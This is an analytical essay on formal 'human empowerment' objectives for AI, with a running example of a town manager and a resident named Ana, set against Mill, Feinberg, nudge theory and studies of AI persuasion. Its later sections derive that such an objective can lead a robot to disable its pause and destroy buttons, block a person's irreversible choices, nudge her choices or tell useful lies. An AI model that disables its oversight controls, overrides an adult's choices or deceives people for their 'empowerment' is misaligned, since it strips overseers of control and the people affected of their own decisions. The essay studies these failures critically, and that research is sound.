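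With ξ = 1, no gain to Ben can make up for the loss of Ana's last binary choice if he already has at least 1 bit. The proof takes two steps:

1. Before the change, Ana's shortfall is ½ and Ben's is at most ½, so the total is at most 1.
2. Afterwards, Ana's shortfall is 1, and Ben's is still above zero however much power he gains, so the total is more than 1.

The total shortfall has therefore risen, and a manager that wants to keep it low won't make the trade.

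The proof depends on only one person being in Ben's position. Ana's loss adds ½ to the total, and several people in his position can easily save more than that together.

| What each of the others gains | How many others outweigh Ana's last choice |
|---|---|
| From 2 options to 8 | 2 |
| From 8 options to 16 | 9 |
| From 8 options to 9 | 37 |

So if 37 neighbours with eight plans each could gain a ninth by leaving Ana with no choice at all, the formula would favour doing it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* states that the gains of k other people who start with 1 bit each can never outweigh someone's last bit as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protecting Ana against a thousand neighbours who start with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 10. A person with two options would then count about a thousandth as much as a person with none, so the manager would attend to almost nobody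 except the worst off.

Heitzig and Potham relate this protection to minimal individual rights. That comparison is too generous at ξ = 1, because people usually think a few dozen small benefits to others cannot override a right.

The manager usually scores best by dividing a resource evenly, but not if the resource works much better whole. Suppose a machine would give Ana or Ben 1 bit of power if one of them had all of it, but only a quarter of a bit each if they shared it, and neither has any other power. Sharing leaves a total shortfall of about 1.68, and giving it all to one person leaves 1.5, so the manager would give the machine to one of them and leave the other with no power.

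The sum also omits the manager's own power. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens a series of boxes full of switches, and only the robot can read most of the switches. To raise the person's power as fast as possible, it hands over the few switches she can use, keeps the rest, and moves on to the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than she does, and it may use the extra switches if that is the only way to open more boxes. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the robot's gains in power, whereas goal-based power does so only if they reduce what people can achieve.

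### Rules that everyone can keep at once

These trade-offs arise because the manager has to maximise something that people compete for. An empty shop in the town could give Ana more power as a bakery or Ben more power as a workshop, but the manager can't give both of them full use of it. Ana's empowerment also isn't well defined until someone specifies what Ben will do with the shop.

A prohibition needn't have this problem. Ana, Ben and the manager can all refrain from drugging one another, and they can refrain from drugging a newcomer as well.

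The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* that a genuine set of rights must be compossible. According to a review from the Cato Institute, this means that people must be able to perform all the actions the rights permit together. Rights understood as interests fail this test because interests can conflict. A commentary on Steiner in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* compares rights to rights of way on a road. Drivers could stop at every junction and argue about whose journey matters more, but they get home sooner if a rule already settles who goes first. A manager that maximises a sum of power is more like a judge at the junction who compares the drivers' journeys, except that it compares what people could do rather than what they want to do.

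Steiner holds that rights are compossible if and only if they never cover the same thing, such as the same place at the same time. The 2018 article *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* argues that this lack of overlap is sufficient but not necessary, because actions can overlap and still be jointly possible, as when Ana crosses a square while Ben plays the violin in it. Separate spheres are therefore a safe way to make rules consistent, but people can share some things without conflict.

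Boundaries around people's inner states, senses and actions are mostly separate in this way, but not perfectly. Smoke from Ben's stove enters Ana's lungs without passing through her senses, so a rule that allowed no leakage would forbid him to heat his house. A workable rule has to allow some leakage, and somebody must then compare their interests again to decide how much smoke Ana must accept for Ben to keep warm.

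Consistency alone also guarantees very little. Rules that give the manager every road in town and leave Ana only her own body are still consistent. Steiner's theory of justice needed a further premise, that people have equal fundamental rights. Critch's definition of a boundary has no equivalent premise for roads, shops or anything else outside a person.

### Who counts as a person

Any sum over people requires a list of whom to include. Heitzig and Potham say only that questions about population ethics and about who counts as human may arise in very large settings. Minds that run as software would make these questions pressing because their owners could copy the minds. Some effects of copying follow directly from the formulas.

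One problem is that adding people lowers the aggregate power. With ξ = 1, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* assigns an aggregate of 3 bits to a town with one resident who has 3 bits of power. With two such residents the aggregate is 2 bits, and with four it is 1. This follows from an axiom that a newcomer with unlimited power should leave the aggregate unchanged, so anyone with less power must lower it. A manager that could influence the size of the population would have a reason to discourage births and to prevent anyone from copying a digital mind.

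Copies that already exist would have the opposite effect. The formula treats everybody on the list alike, so 37 copies with eight options each would count as much as 37 neighbours, and one more option for each copy would outweigh Ana's last choice. Whoever owned the computers could attract the manager's help by running more copies. Counting all the copies as one person would prevent this, but would be hard to defend once the copies had led different lives.

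A boundary rule works better with large numbers of minds, because a new mind's boundary takes nothing away from Ana's. Critch's formulas would also count some copying as exfiltration, such as reading a mind's inner states directly from memory. But the copies would still need electricity and space, and a boundary rule doesn't determine how much of either they may take from Ana.

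## Steering a person's choices while leaving every option open

Every January Ana ticks one of eight plans on a registration form. In past years she has ticked each equally often. This year the manager prints plan 1 at the top. Because Ana is busy and tends to take the first thing on a list, she picks plan 1 with 90% probability, and the remaining 10% is split equally among the other seven. Those seven are all still on the form, and each would still reliably lead to its own outcome.

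Ana's empowerment is 3 bits both before and after the change, because empowerment is a maximum over every way she could choose, and she could still choose evenly. The manager can therefore change her behaviour by any amount without changing her score, provided it doesn't change the plans. Her option set is also unchanged.

Effective empowerment, which uses the way she actually chooses, does fall. Since the plans are reliable, it equals the entropy of her choice:

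$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 \;-\; 7\cdot\tfrac{1}{70}\log_2\tfrac{1}{70} \;\approx\; 0.137 + 0.613 \;=\; 0.75 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose the manager never touched the form, and Ana picks plan 1 nine years in ten because she likes it. The probabilities are the same, so her effective empowerment is again 0.75 bits. The formula includes only the probabilities, not their causes, so it can't be used to distinguish steering from a settled preference.

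Watching for changes helps a little. A fall from 3 bits to 0.75 shows that Ana's choices have changed, but she may have tried plan 1 and loved it. Some steering also causes no fall. If she used to pick plan 5 nine years in ten, and the manager gets her to pick plan 1 nine years in ten instead, the measure is 0.75 bits both before and after.

### Goal-based power and useful falsehoods

Goal-based power does better with the reordered form, because it depends on how often Ana would get each thing she might want. Say she ticks the first box out of habit nine times in ten, and otherwise ticks the plan she wants. If she wants plan 1 she always gets it, and if she wants any other plan she gets it 10% of the time. With ζ = 2, her power is

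$$\log_2\left(1^2 + 7\cdot 0.1^2\right) \approx 0.10 \text{ bits},$$

down from 3. If she merely liked plan 1 and paid attention to the form, it would still be 3 bits. So this measure can separate the two cases, as long as the manager's model of Ana includes her habit.

Goal-based power fails as a protection when the manager changes what Ana wants. The calculation takes each goal in turn and works out how Ana would fare if she had it. If the manager persuades her to want plan 1, but she could still carry out any other plan if she wanted to, her power stays at 3 bits. A robot whose only objective is goal-based power has no particular reason to persuade her, since its objective doesn't favor any of her possible goals. Ana's manager does favor some goals over others, so a rule that protected only her goal-based power would leave it free to steer her toward them.

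The objective can also reward deception directly. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another when knowing the truth would let them achieve less. They have in mind coordination problems and dilemmas in which people who understand each other correctly usually settle on a bad outcome. Suppose carts can use a snowed-in lane only if Ana and Ben both dig, and each will dig only if the other seems likely to stay indoors. A manager could tell each that the other is staying in. Both would then dig, and both could reach more goals than if they had known the truth.

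*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists this prediction about incentives among hypotheses that it does not analyse formally. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and how they really behave. They also doubt that such deception is clearly undesirable, since the robot would deceive people only when doing so raised their aggregate power. Ana might well object anyway, and the penalty would not cover true but one-sided statements about her plans.

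### Influence that enters through the senses

A boundary rule fails to catch the form for a simpler reason. Ana reads the form, so the order of the plans influences her through her eyes, and Critch's definition counts influence by that route as legitimate. The form therefore causes no infiltration, and neither would a persuasive letter or a lie.

The post *agent membranes and formalizing safety* suggests that people whose mental boundary is intact are not being manipulated. In the comments, a reader tested this idea with a list of awkward cases, including three about steering, and davidad gave verdicts on them.

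| What someone does to you | Does it pierce your boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracts you by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Offers you a bad trade, knowing you'll accept because of an advertisement you just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency but did not corrupt it |
| Shows you the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect fits a model of typical human interactions |

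Davidad makes exceptions for sounds that cause damage and for stimuli far outside the range people normally meet, but the manager's form is neither. Ana already had the habit of taking the first item, so printing plan 1 at the top looks most like the second case, where he is most certain that nothing has gone wrong.

Whether advertising is acceptable also depends on what counts as typical. Davidad observes that existing advertising is "already pretty bad", but a model of ordinary human life has to include it. If persuasion by AI systems also becomes ordinary, a model fitted to ordinary life would permit more of it.

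Davidad calls this a weak point of the boundaries concept and says it needs further criteria against psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion. One of the two he proposes is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Supervisory AIs of roughly human ability, kept in isolation, would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The ban would stop the manager from arguing for plan 1, but also from telling Ana that a bridge is out. It might not stop the manager from reordering the list, because the order of a list carries little meaning. Another commenter thought the ban was "probably not on the table", since companies and governments already use such systems to influence people.

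Davidad also proposes adopting a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven, but warns that this requires treating people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which is not entirely accurate as science. The form also shows why a test for deception may not be enough, because Ana could tick the first box without believing anything false about any of the plans.

### Libertarian paternalism

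The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend this kind of influence, which they call libertarian paternalism. In *Nudge* (2008), they argue that governments and employers should arrange choices so that people tend to do what is good for them, while leaving them free to do otherwise. A nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria manager who notices that people take more of whatever food comes first. They argue that because the food has to come in some order, the manager may as well put the healthy dishes at the front.

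This applies to Ana's form too, since one plan has to be at the top. A manager who wanted no influence could shuffle the list each year, but Ana would then get whichever plan happened to come first. Thaler and Sunstein would prefer an order that makes people better off by their own judgment.

One autonomy objection to that standard comes from the economist Robert Sugden, who argues that people often have no settled judgement that is independent of how the options are presented. If Ana takes plan 1 when it comes first and plan 5 when plan 5 does, it isn't clear which choice reveals her own view. The manager then has to rely on its own view instead.

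Others object to how nudges work. In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch grant that a nudge leaves people's options intact, but argue that a nudge that exploits a flaw in how people decide reduces their control over their own deliberation, while giving them reasons does not. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), Luc Bovens adds that such nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them.

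Thaler and Sunstein reply that a nudge should be easy to avoid and that whoever uses it should be willing to defend it publicly. These conditions are sensible for a cafeteria, where one arrangement serves everybody and many customers ignore it. They protect Ana much less, because a manager that can predict how she will respond to each possible form can leave her free to opt out when it predicts that she won't.

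### How far AI systems already steer people

The 90% in Ana's example is an assumption. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a real system can shift a real choice when every option remains available. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a Kindle catalogue and chose one book to receive. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

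Because the sponsored books were a random sample, people who followed only their own taste would have picked one about 20% of the time.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
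| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the accuracy figures, anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. So a conversation might move Ana as far as 90%, but a reordered menu would probably fall well short of that.

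Warning people that the chatbot would promote certain books, and visibly labeling each of those books, lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not a significant change. Concealing the persuasion made it weaker but harder to notice. A manager might therefore lose very little influence by meeting Thaler and Sunstein's publicity condition.

Salvi and colleagues also let people swap their book for one dollar. Roughly a third kept the book, and persuasion did not significantly change that share. After the experimenters revealed which books were sponsored and why, the share fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, but most people who had kept a book still wanted it. This could mean that the steering did them no harm, or that a person's later approval is poor evidence about whether anyone steered her. The second conclusion seems at least as well supported, because the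 books the chatbot praised were chosen at random.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people rated their options before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to manipulative agents shifted significantly towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Some of these agents had only a hidden objective, while others also had established manipulation strategies, which did not add to the harm. Banning a list of known techniques might therefore achieve little if the system kept its hidden objective.

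*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities. In the paper's example, someone who values a forest asks an AI to write a public comment about it, and the comment misstates her position. She is disempowered on this definition, although a measure of her capacities would show no loss because she could have written the comment herself.

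Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for any of these distortions. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of those, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages for a user over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some users who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The analysis mostly measures potential, because a transcript seldom shows what a person valued or did afterwards.

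Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. This may reflect a genuine wish to defer. But a developer who trains an assistant on people's immediate approval may be training it to steer them, even if nobody intends this.

### Three possible repairs

Salvi and colleagues could distinguish steering from taste because they knew what people would have picked without being steered. A formula for protecting Ana needs a similar comparison, and AI researchers have suggested several.

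Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, proposed in 2024 to compare the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. His formula multiplies two factors:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi)\times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big).$$

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and P(V | π) gives the probabilities of the values the person will end up with. The function sim is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For the first factor, empowerment, Harms uses the amount by which the AI's policy raises the person's power, rather than channel capacity. He defines her power as how much better things turn out, by her own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on values drawn at random.

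The two factors catch different kinds of steering. If Ana ticks the first box whatever she wants, her actions no longer express her values, and her power falls. If the manager changes what she wants, the similarity falls. Suppose she would have been equally likely to favour any plan, and under the manager's influence she favours plan 1 with 90% probability and each of the others with probability 1/70. If sim measures how much the two distributions overlap, it is

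$$\tfrac18 + 7\cdot\tfrac1{70} = 0.225,$$

so the manager keeps less than a quarter of its credit for empowering her. If she would have liked plan 1 anyway, the similarity is 1. This separates the two cases that both gave 0.75 bits.

But the penalty applies to any change in her values, including one she would welcome. Harms gives the example of an AI that talks to someone about the history of philosophy. He offered the measure as a stopgap and has since warned that his formalism has critical flaws. The penalty can also apply when the AI protects Ana from other people's influence. If a salesman would have talked her into something while the AI did nothing, protecting her from him moves her values away from the baseline. Harms has suggested comparing with a world in which the AI pauses only for a moment. That would allow the protection but also make slow steering hard to detect, since each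 baseline would already include the effects of the earlier steps.

Another approach is to make the AI indifferent to what the person decides, so that it supplies relevant information without aiming at any particular decision. The Kindle experiments suggest a way to measure this. Suppose someone picked the manager's favourite plan at random each year, and Ana followed it 90% of the time. Her choice would be uncertain by 3 bits to someone who didn't know the favourite, and by 0.75 bits to someone who did. Knowing the favourite would therefore provide 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits of information about her choice. It would provide none if she chose plan 1 because she liked it, whatever the manager favoured.

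Outside an experiment, the manager favours plan 1 for reasons, not because its opinion was drawn by lot. If it explains those reasons and Ana agrees, her choice will follow its opinion just as closely as if it had tricked her. Indifference would rule out both the explanation and the trick. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that this would sacrifice too much. He wants advanced AI to explain important and unintuitive facts, and doubts that it can do so without caring whether people end up understanding them. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and looks for a better explanation. In doing so, the teacher is optimising the student's beliefs, and people's desires depend on their beliefs.

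A commenter on the post suggests, as a compromise, that the AI aim to help people understand the evidence but not to have them reach any particular conclusion. This seems the most promising form of the idea, though the AI would still choose which evidence to explain first and at what length.

The remaining repair judges an AI's influence against what Ana would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. The AI would be giving counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away from it. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, or that everyone would like the result if it did. He also has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract motive.

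The way of life a person settles on might depend on which experiences she has first. Suppose Ana starts at 0, undecided between two ways of life, and a series of experiences moves her by ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on, each in one direction or the other. If the first moves her to +½, the later ones can't take her below 0, because they add up to at most ½. Whoever chooses the first experience therefore decides which side she ends on. Another comment on the post, which describes a proposal from the research group ARC Theory, has a similar example. The proposal is to consult all the people Ana might become under the different actions the AI could take. If the possible experiences are balanced, the combined judgement of these future selves leaves her where she started. The commenter admits that it is hard to say how much weight each future self should get.

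A test based on what a person would choose after reflection also permits bad methods. If Ana would eventually have settled on plan 1, a manager that lies to get her there still passes the test. And until someone carries out the reflection, the manager can only estimate the result, so it can present its own preference for plan 1 as what Ana would want on reflection. Berlin warned against this use of a person's "real" self to overrule her actual wishes.

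### Can any definition separate counsel from manipulation?

Byrnes suspects that all such repairs will fail because the distinction has no precise basis. He is looking for a definition that would hold up inside a very capable AI that also pursues other goals, and he doubts that one exists for manipulation, empowerment or corrigibility.

He argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation treats free will as having no causes. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and she presses it, people say that Bob was really responsible. They call this manipulation because they trace the act back to his free will rather than hers, and they look for no causes beyond that. But desires do have causes. Someone with an empty stomach, for example, wants food partly because of a hormone in the blood. The better an AI can model Ana, the more her decisions will look like the results of circumstances that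 it can change, and the less sense it will make to speak of leaving the decision to her.

People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes observes that humans who become good at changing others' desires mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. He expects that an AI with a mild aversion to manipulation and a strong wish for some outcome would likewise gradually change what people want and call it helpful advice.

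Byrnes objected to Harms's stopgap, arguing that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he did worry about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts, but he distinguished values from plans. His measure allows an AI to change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it is closed, but would penalise one that changes how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his criticism may have been overstated, though he still didn't see how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of brain-like AI he studies.

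The distinction helps with much of what the manager might say to Ana. The manager may tell her that the road for plan 5 is closed, but it must not manipulate her feelings so that she stops caring about the coast. The distinction helps less when she hasn't yet decided what she values. If she is torn between her family and a career in medicine, an honest account of a doctor's life both informs her plans and shapes her values.

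Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that empowering people is almost all that AI alignment needs. Byrnes read him as expecting an AI to learn what it means for itself not to be manipulated, and then apply the idea to humans. Byrnes doubted this would work. He argued that an AI with the goal of making paperclips resists having that goal changed only because it would then make fewer paperclips, whereas people are still finding out what they want and welcome some of the changes. Cannell replied that this was not quite his view. He agreed that people's changeable desires are a problem for any approach, and wrote that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated". In his view, an AI that maximised human empowerment might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. He compared this trade-off to the one parents face with children, which suggests that empowerment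 may not prevent paternalism.

Other commenters thought Byrnes had given up too early. One pointed out that a plain case of deception can be described without any mysterious free will. A tells H something false, H acts on it, and the act serves A's preferences instead of H's. Another argued that any general intelligence must divide problems among parts of itself that don't overwrite one another's goals, so some workable notion of non-manipulation probably exists, even if nobody can state it yet. Byrnes was not persuaded, because he doesn't think human minds have separate parts in that sense.

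Another suggestion is that a change of mind is legitimate if the person would have trusted the process that produced it before it began. Most people who have never taken heroin expect that they would enjoy it and want more, but they don't regard that later desire as a better-informed version of their own. By the same test, Ana might accept a year of reading about medicine and reject a form whose layout determines her choice. The commenter who proposed this concedes that it mostly shifts the problem to defining a trustworthy process, which may be as complicated as human values themselves. The test also requires Ana to predict what the process will do to her. According to another exchange in the comments, people who willingly enter therapy or coaching sometimes feel afterwards that the therapist or coach manipulated them, and Ana would be judging a persuader more capable than any she has met.

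## Blocking a choice to keep later options open

Unlike a manager that steers Ana, a manager that only wants her to have as many options as possible has no particular outcome in mind for her. It can still have a reason to stop her choosing, because using one option often destroys others. The *Lunar Lander* copilot blocked a choice in this way, on a small scale, when it hovered while the players wanted to land.

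### What plan 8 costs

Plan 8 is the only plan Ana could never undo. Suppose the manager looks two years ahead. If Ana takes any of plans 1 to 7 this year, she can choose from all eight again next year. If she takes plan 8, she can only continue with it next year. The manager can block plan 8 for this year.

Let p be the chance that Ana would take plan 8 if it were open. A manager that measures her empowerment every January and adds up the results gets

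$$\text{open: } 3 + 3(1-p) = 6 - 3p, \qquad \text{blocked: } \log_2 7 + 3 \approx 5.81.$$

Blocking plan 8 reduces Ana's empowerment by log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits this year and preserves 3 bits next year if she would have taken the plan. The manager therefore blocks it once p, the probability that she would take it, exceeds 0.19/3, or about 6.4%. If Ana is equally likely to choose any of the eight plans, p is 12.5%, so the manager blocks plan 8.

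So the manager leaves plan 8 open only while it thinks she is unlikely to want it. Looking further ahead makes this worse, because over ten years, with the same p every year, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. A manager that always looks one year further ahead will repeat the calculation every January, so Ana may never get plan 8. Quasi-option value would justify a delay only while she still had something to learn, but this calculation has the same result even when she already knows everything about the plan.

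Suppose the manager measures Ana's empowerment once, from today, over both years together, and the final state records both years' plans. Ana can then bring about 7 × 8 + 1 = 57 different histories with plan 8 open, and 56 with it blocked.

| What the manager measures | Plan 8 open | Plan 8 blocked this year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment each January, added up | 6 − 3p bits | 5.81 bits | Block if p is above 6.4% |
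| Empowerment over both years, measured today | 5.83 bits | 5.81 bits | Leave open |

The result in the second row doesn't depend on p because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways Ana could choose. Removing an option can never raise that maximum, so a manager that measures empowerment once, from the present, never gains by a simple ban. The yearly sum differs because it also scores Ana's position after she has chosen, so a choice that narrows her life counts as a loss. In the single measurement, that choice counts as one of the things she can do.

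The single measurement protects plan 8 by only 0.03 bits, so the choice between them is less easy than that makes it look. If the manager could replace plan 8 with a reversible plan, Ana would have 8 × 8 = 64 histories, or 6 bits, and the manager would make the swap even if she wanted plan 8.

### Pills, confirmations and stop buttons

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power accounts for how a person is likely to behave, and their robot adds up its effects over time. Their approach therefore resembles the yearly sum, and they derive several similar results.

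In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can give a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. Awake, she has as much power as a choice among x reliable goals. In a coma, she can reach only one goal, which is staying alive. Having the pill adds v to her x goals, where v is between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliably she could get into a coma if she wanted to. If she takes the pill with probability p at each time step, and the robot discounts the future by γ per step, then for large x it provides the pill only if

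$$p \lesssim \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}.$$

With x = 100 and γ = 0.99, the chance per step must be below about v/10⁶, which is at most one in a million. The limit is this low because the robot tries to reduce her shortfall, which is 1/n for someone with n reliable options. The pill lowers her shortfall by at most about 1/10,000 while she is awake, whereas the coma raises it by almost 1 and would last through all later steps, which together count about 99 times as much as the present one.

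Few people would object to a robot that withheld this pill. But the formula has no term for harm, only for how little a person in a coma can do, so the same reasoning covers any choice that leaves someone with one option, including one she would love. Because of the x² it is also strictest with people who have the most options. For Ana's two years, the shortfall gives a threshold of

$$p = \frac{1/7 - 1/8}{1 - 1/8} \approx 2.0\%,$$

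well below the 6.4% from the plain sum. The exponent that evens out power over time makes the robot stricter still. At the value of 1.1 from Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the threshold falls to about 1.8%, because the exponent gives extra weight to severe losses.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* extends the prediction by hypothesizing, without formal analysis, that the robot would be even less willing to provide means of harming other people.

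Repeatedly asking for confirmation is a milder way to delay a choice. In the 2026 model, if Ana errs 10% of the time and the robot obeys at once, her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, is 89%. One request for confirmation raises it to 96.4%, and a second lowers it to 95.8%. If she counted each step of delay as a 0.1% loss instead of 1%, two requests would be best.

Asking helps Ana by correcting her mistakes, but the robot also has another reason to ask. Until it carries out an irreversible command, she can still change her mind, so delay preserves her power. The figures above leave this out because they assume a robot that cares only about her present power. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot that also valued her later power would ask more often. They expect it to obey in the end, but the coma pill suggests that it might not always, since a robot with the same objective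 would withhold an option altogether if the later loss were large enough.

The robot may also protect itself from the person it serves. Suppose it can disable its pause button and its destroy button. Each working button lets her do more, but she loses the robot's help for as long as it is off. Suppose she has 100 goals' worth of power with its help and 90 without. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot leaves the pause button working if it expects her to pause it on fewer than about one step in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless it expects her hardly ever to press it. If she pauses the robot once in a hundred steps, the limit for the destroy button is about one press in 1,200 steps, according to the paper's equations.

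If the robot's help makes enough of a difference, the robot disables the pause button too. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example, with a 1% chance per step of each button being used, this happened only to a person who could reach about one goal without the robot and 100 with it. But under the equations in the 2026 appendix, with the same figures, she loses both buttons if she could reach fewer than about 49 goals alone. The robot would therefore have a reason to disable the pause button even when its help only slightly more than doubles the number of goals she can reach.

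The more Ana relies on her manager, which runs the roads, the registry and much else, the stronger its reason to stop her from switching it off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests making the robot assume that it may break down, or become corrupted and start minimising people's power. The robot would then avoid making people too dependent on it, which should also weaken its reason to disable the buttons.

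### Mill on selling oneself

Mill considered an extreme version of plan 8 in *On Liberty* (1859). He observes that in most civilised countries, contracts to sell oneself into slavery are void. Others usually leave a person's voluntary acts alone out of regard for his liberty. But a person who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he "should be free not to be free".

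This can be read as a version of the yearly sum, with one free act now weighed against all the free acts that would have followed. On that reading, it would also count against having a child or taking a religious vow, since people give up later freedom when they do either. Yet some commitments are worth making only because nobody can take them back. Mill recognizes the difficulty, saying that his reasons apply far beyond slavery but that the necessities of life continually require people to accept some limit on their freedom.

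Part of Mill's argument doesn't depend on the quantity of freedom. A person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who stays in a job he could leave keeps giving that evidence, but a slave can't, because he isn't free to leave. Mill therefore thinks people should have some liberty to withdraw from almost any engagement that isn't about money, though they may still owe something to those who relied on them.

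The remedy also differs from the manager's. A court that declares the contract void refuses to hold the man to it, but he can still work for his would-be master for as long as he likes. If plan 8 is irreversible because the town registry enforces it, the manager can follow Mill by letting Ana withdraw. She would then have all 64 histories, and there would be nothing left to trade off. But if it is irreversible because of how the world works, there is no contract to void, and the manager would have to stop her from acting, which Mill's example supports much less.

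Elsewhere in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill opposes a policy that the yearly sum would support. Some reformers wanted fewer beer-houses to reduce temptation. Mill objects that this inconveniences everyone because some would abuse the access, and treats working people as children. Suppose the manager has a hundred residents like Ana and expects ten to take plan 8. Blocking it takes 0.19 bits from each resident, about 19 in total, but prevents a loss of 30, so the manager blocks it for everyone. Mill also held that taxing alcohol to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it. The same objection would apply to a manager that kept asking Ana to confirm plan 8.

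### Feinberg on children

The philosopher Joel Feinberg made the best-known argument for keeping someone's options open on her behalf, but his argument was about children. In 1980 he proposed that a child has a "right to an open future". Joseph Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014) that this is a collection of adult rights that others must hold in trust until the child can use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate in advance her right to do so. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) adds that Feinberg's trustee protects these rights partly against the child herself.

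A manager that blocks plan 8 acts as a trustee for Ana as she will be next year. But a trustee is supposed to wait until the person is an adult and can decide for herself, and Ana is already an adult.

Millum thinks the argument fails even for children. He says that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, the borrower has permission, even if Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A young child has no autonomous decision to respect yet, so her future autonomy can't by itself create a duty of this kind today. Ana has made an autonomous decision, and the manager would be overriding it for the sake of one she might make later. This seems the most damaging of the replies to the manager's case.

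Millum also objects to the example of cutting off an infant's legs. Doing so is already an assault, and it destroys the capacity to walk. It doesn't follow that anyone must preserve a large set of possible walks. Empowerment doesn't capture this distinction between capacities and options, because a coma and a lifelong vow can reduce it by the same number of bits, even though a person who has taken a vow can still think and decide within it and a person in a coma can't choose anything.

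Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with "as many open options" as possible, but most philosophers who cite him ask only for a reasonable range. Millum replies that Feinberg's method supports only the maximal version, which has implausible implications, and that the modest version needs another principle to identify which options matter. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he concludes that children have no distinctive right to an open future, and that any justified part of the supposed right rests on their interests or on other rights.

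Maximising options also favours some ways of life over others. *Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020) grants that modern majority culture offers young adults many more options than a traditional religious community such as the Amish. But some options exist only inside the community, so a child who gains the larger set may still lose something. Similarly, plan 8 might be a life available only to people who commit to it permanently. A manager that blocks it gives Ana more choices but also decides against that life on her behalf.

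Such a choice may also change what she values, so neither she nor the manager can judge it well in advance. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* rejects a special right against interference in such transformative choices, but agrees that interference, even by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than people assume.

### Two repairs

One possible repair is to stop maximising. The manager would pursue some other aim, such as carrying out Ana's requests, and would treat her power as a constraint. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives a version for a whole population. For Ana alone, and without the exponent that evens out power over time, an action is permissible if

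$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\big] \;\le\; \frac{D_0}{1-\gamma},$$

where D₀ is her shortfall today and D₁, D₂ and so on are her shortfalls afterwards. In words, the manager must not expect her to end up worse off in power than if today's level lasted forever.

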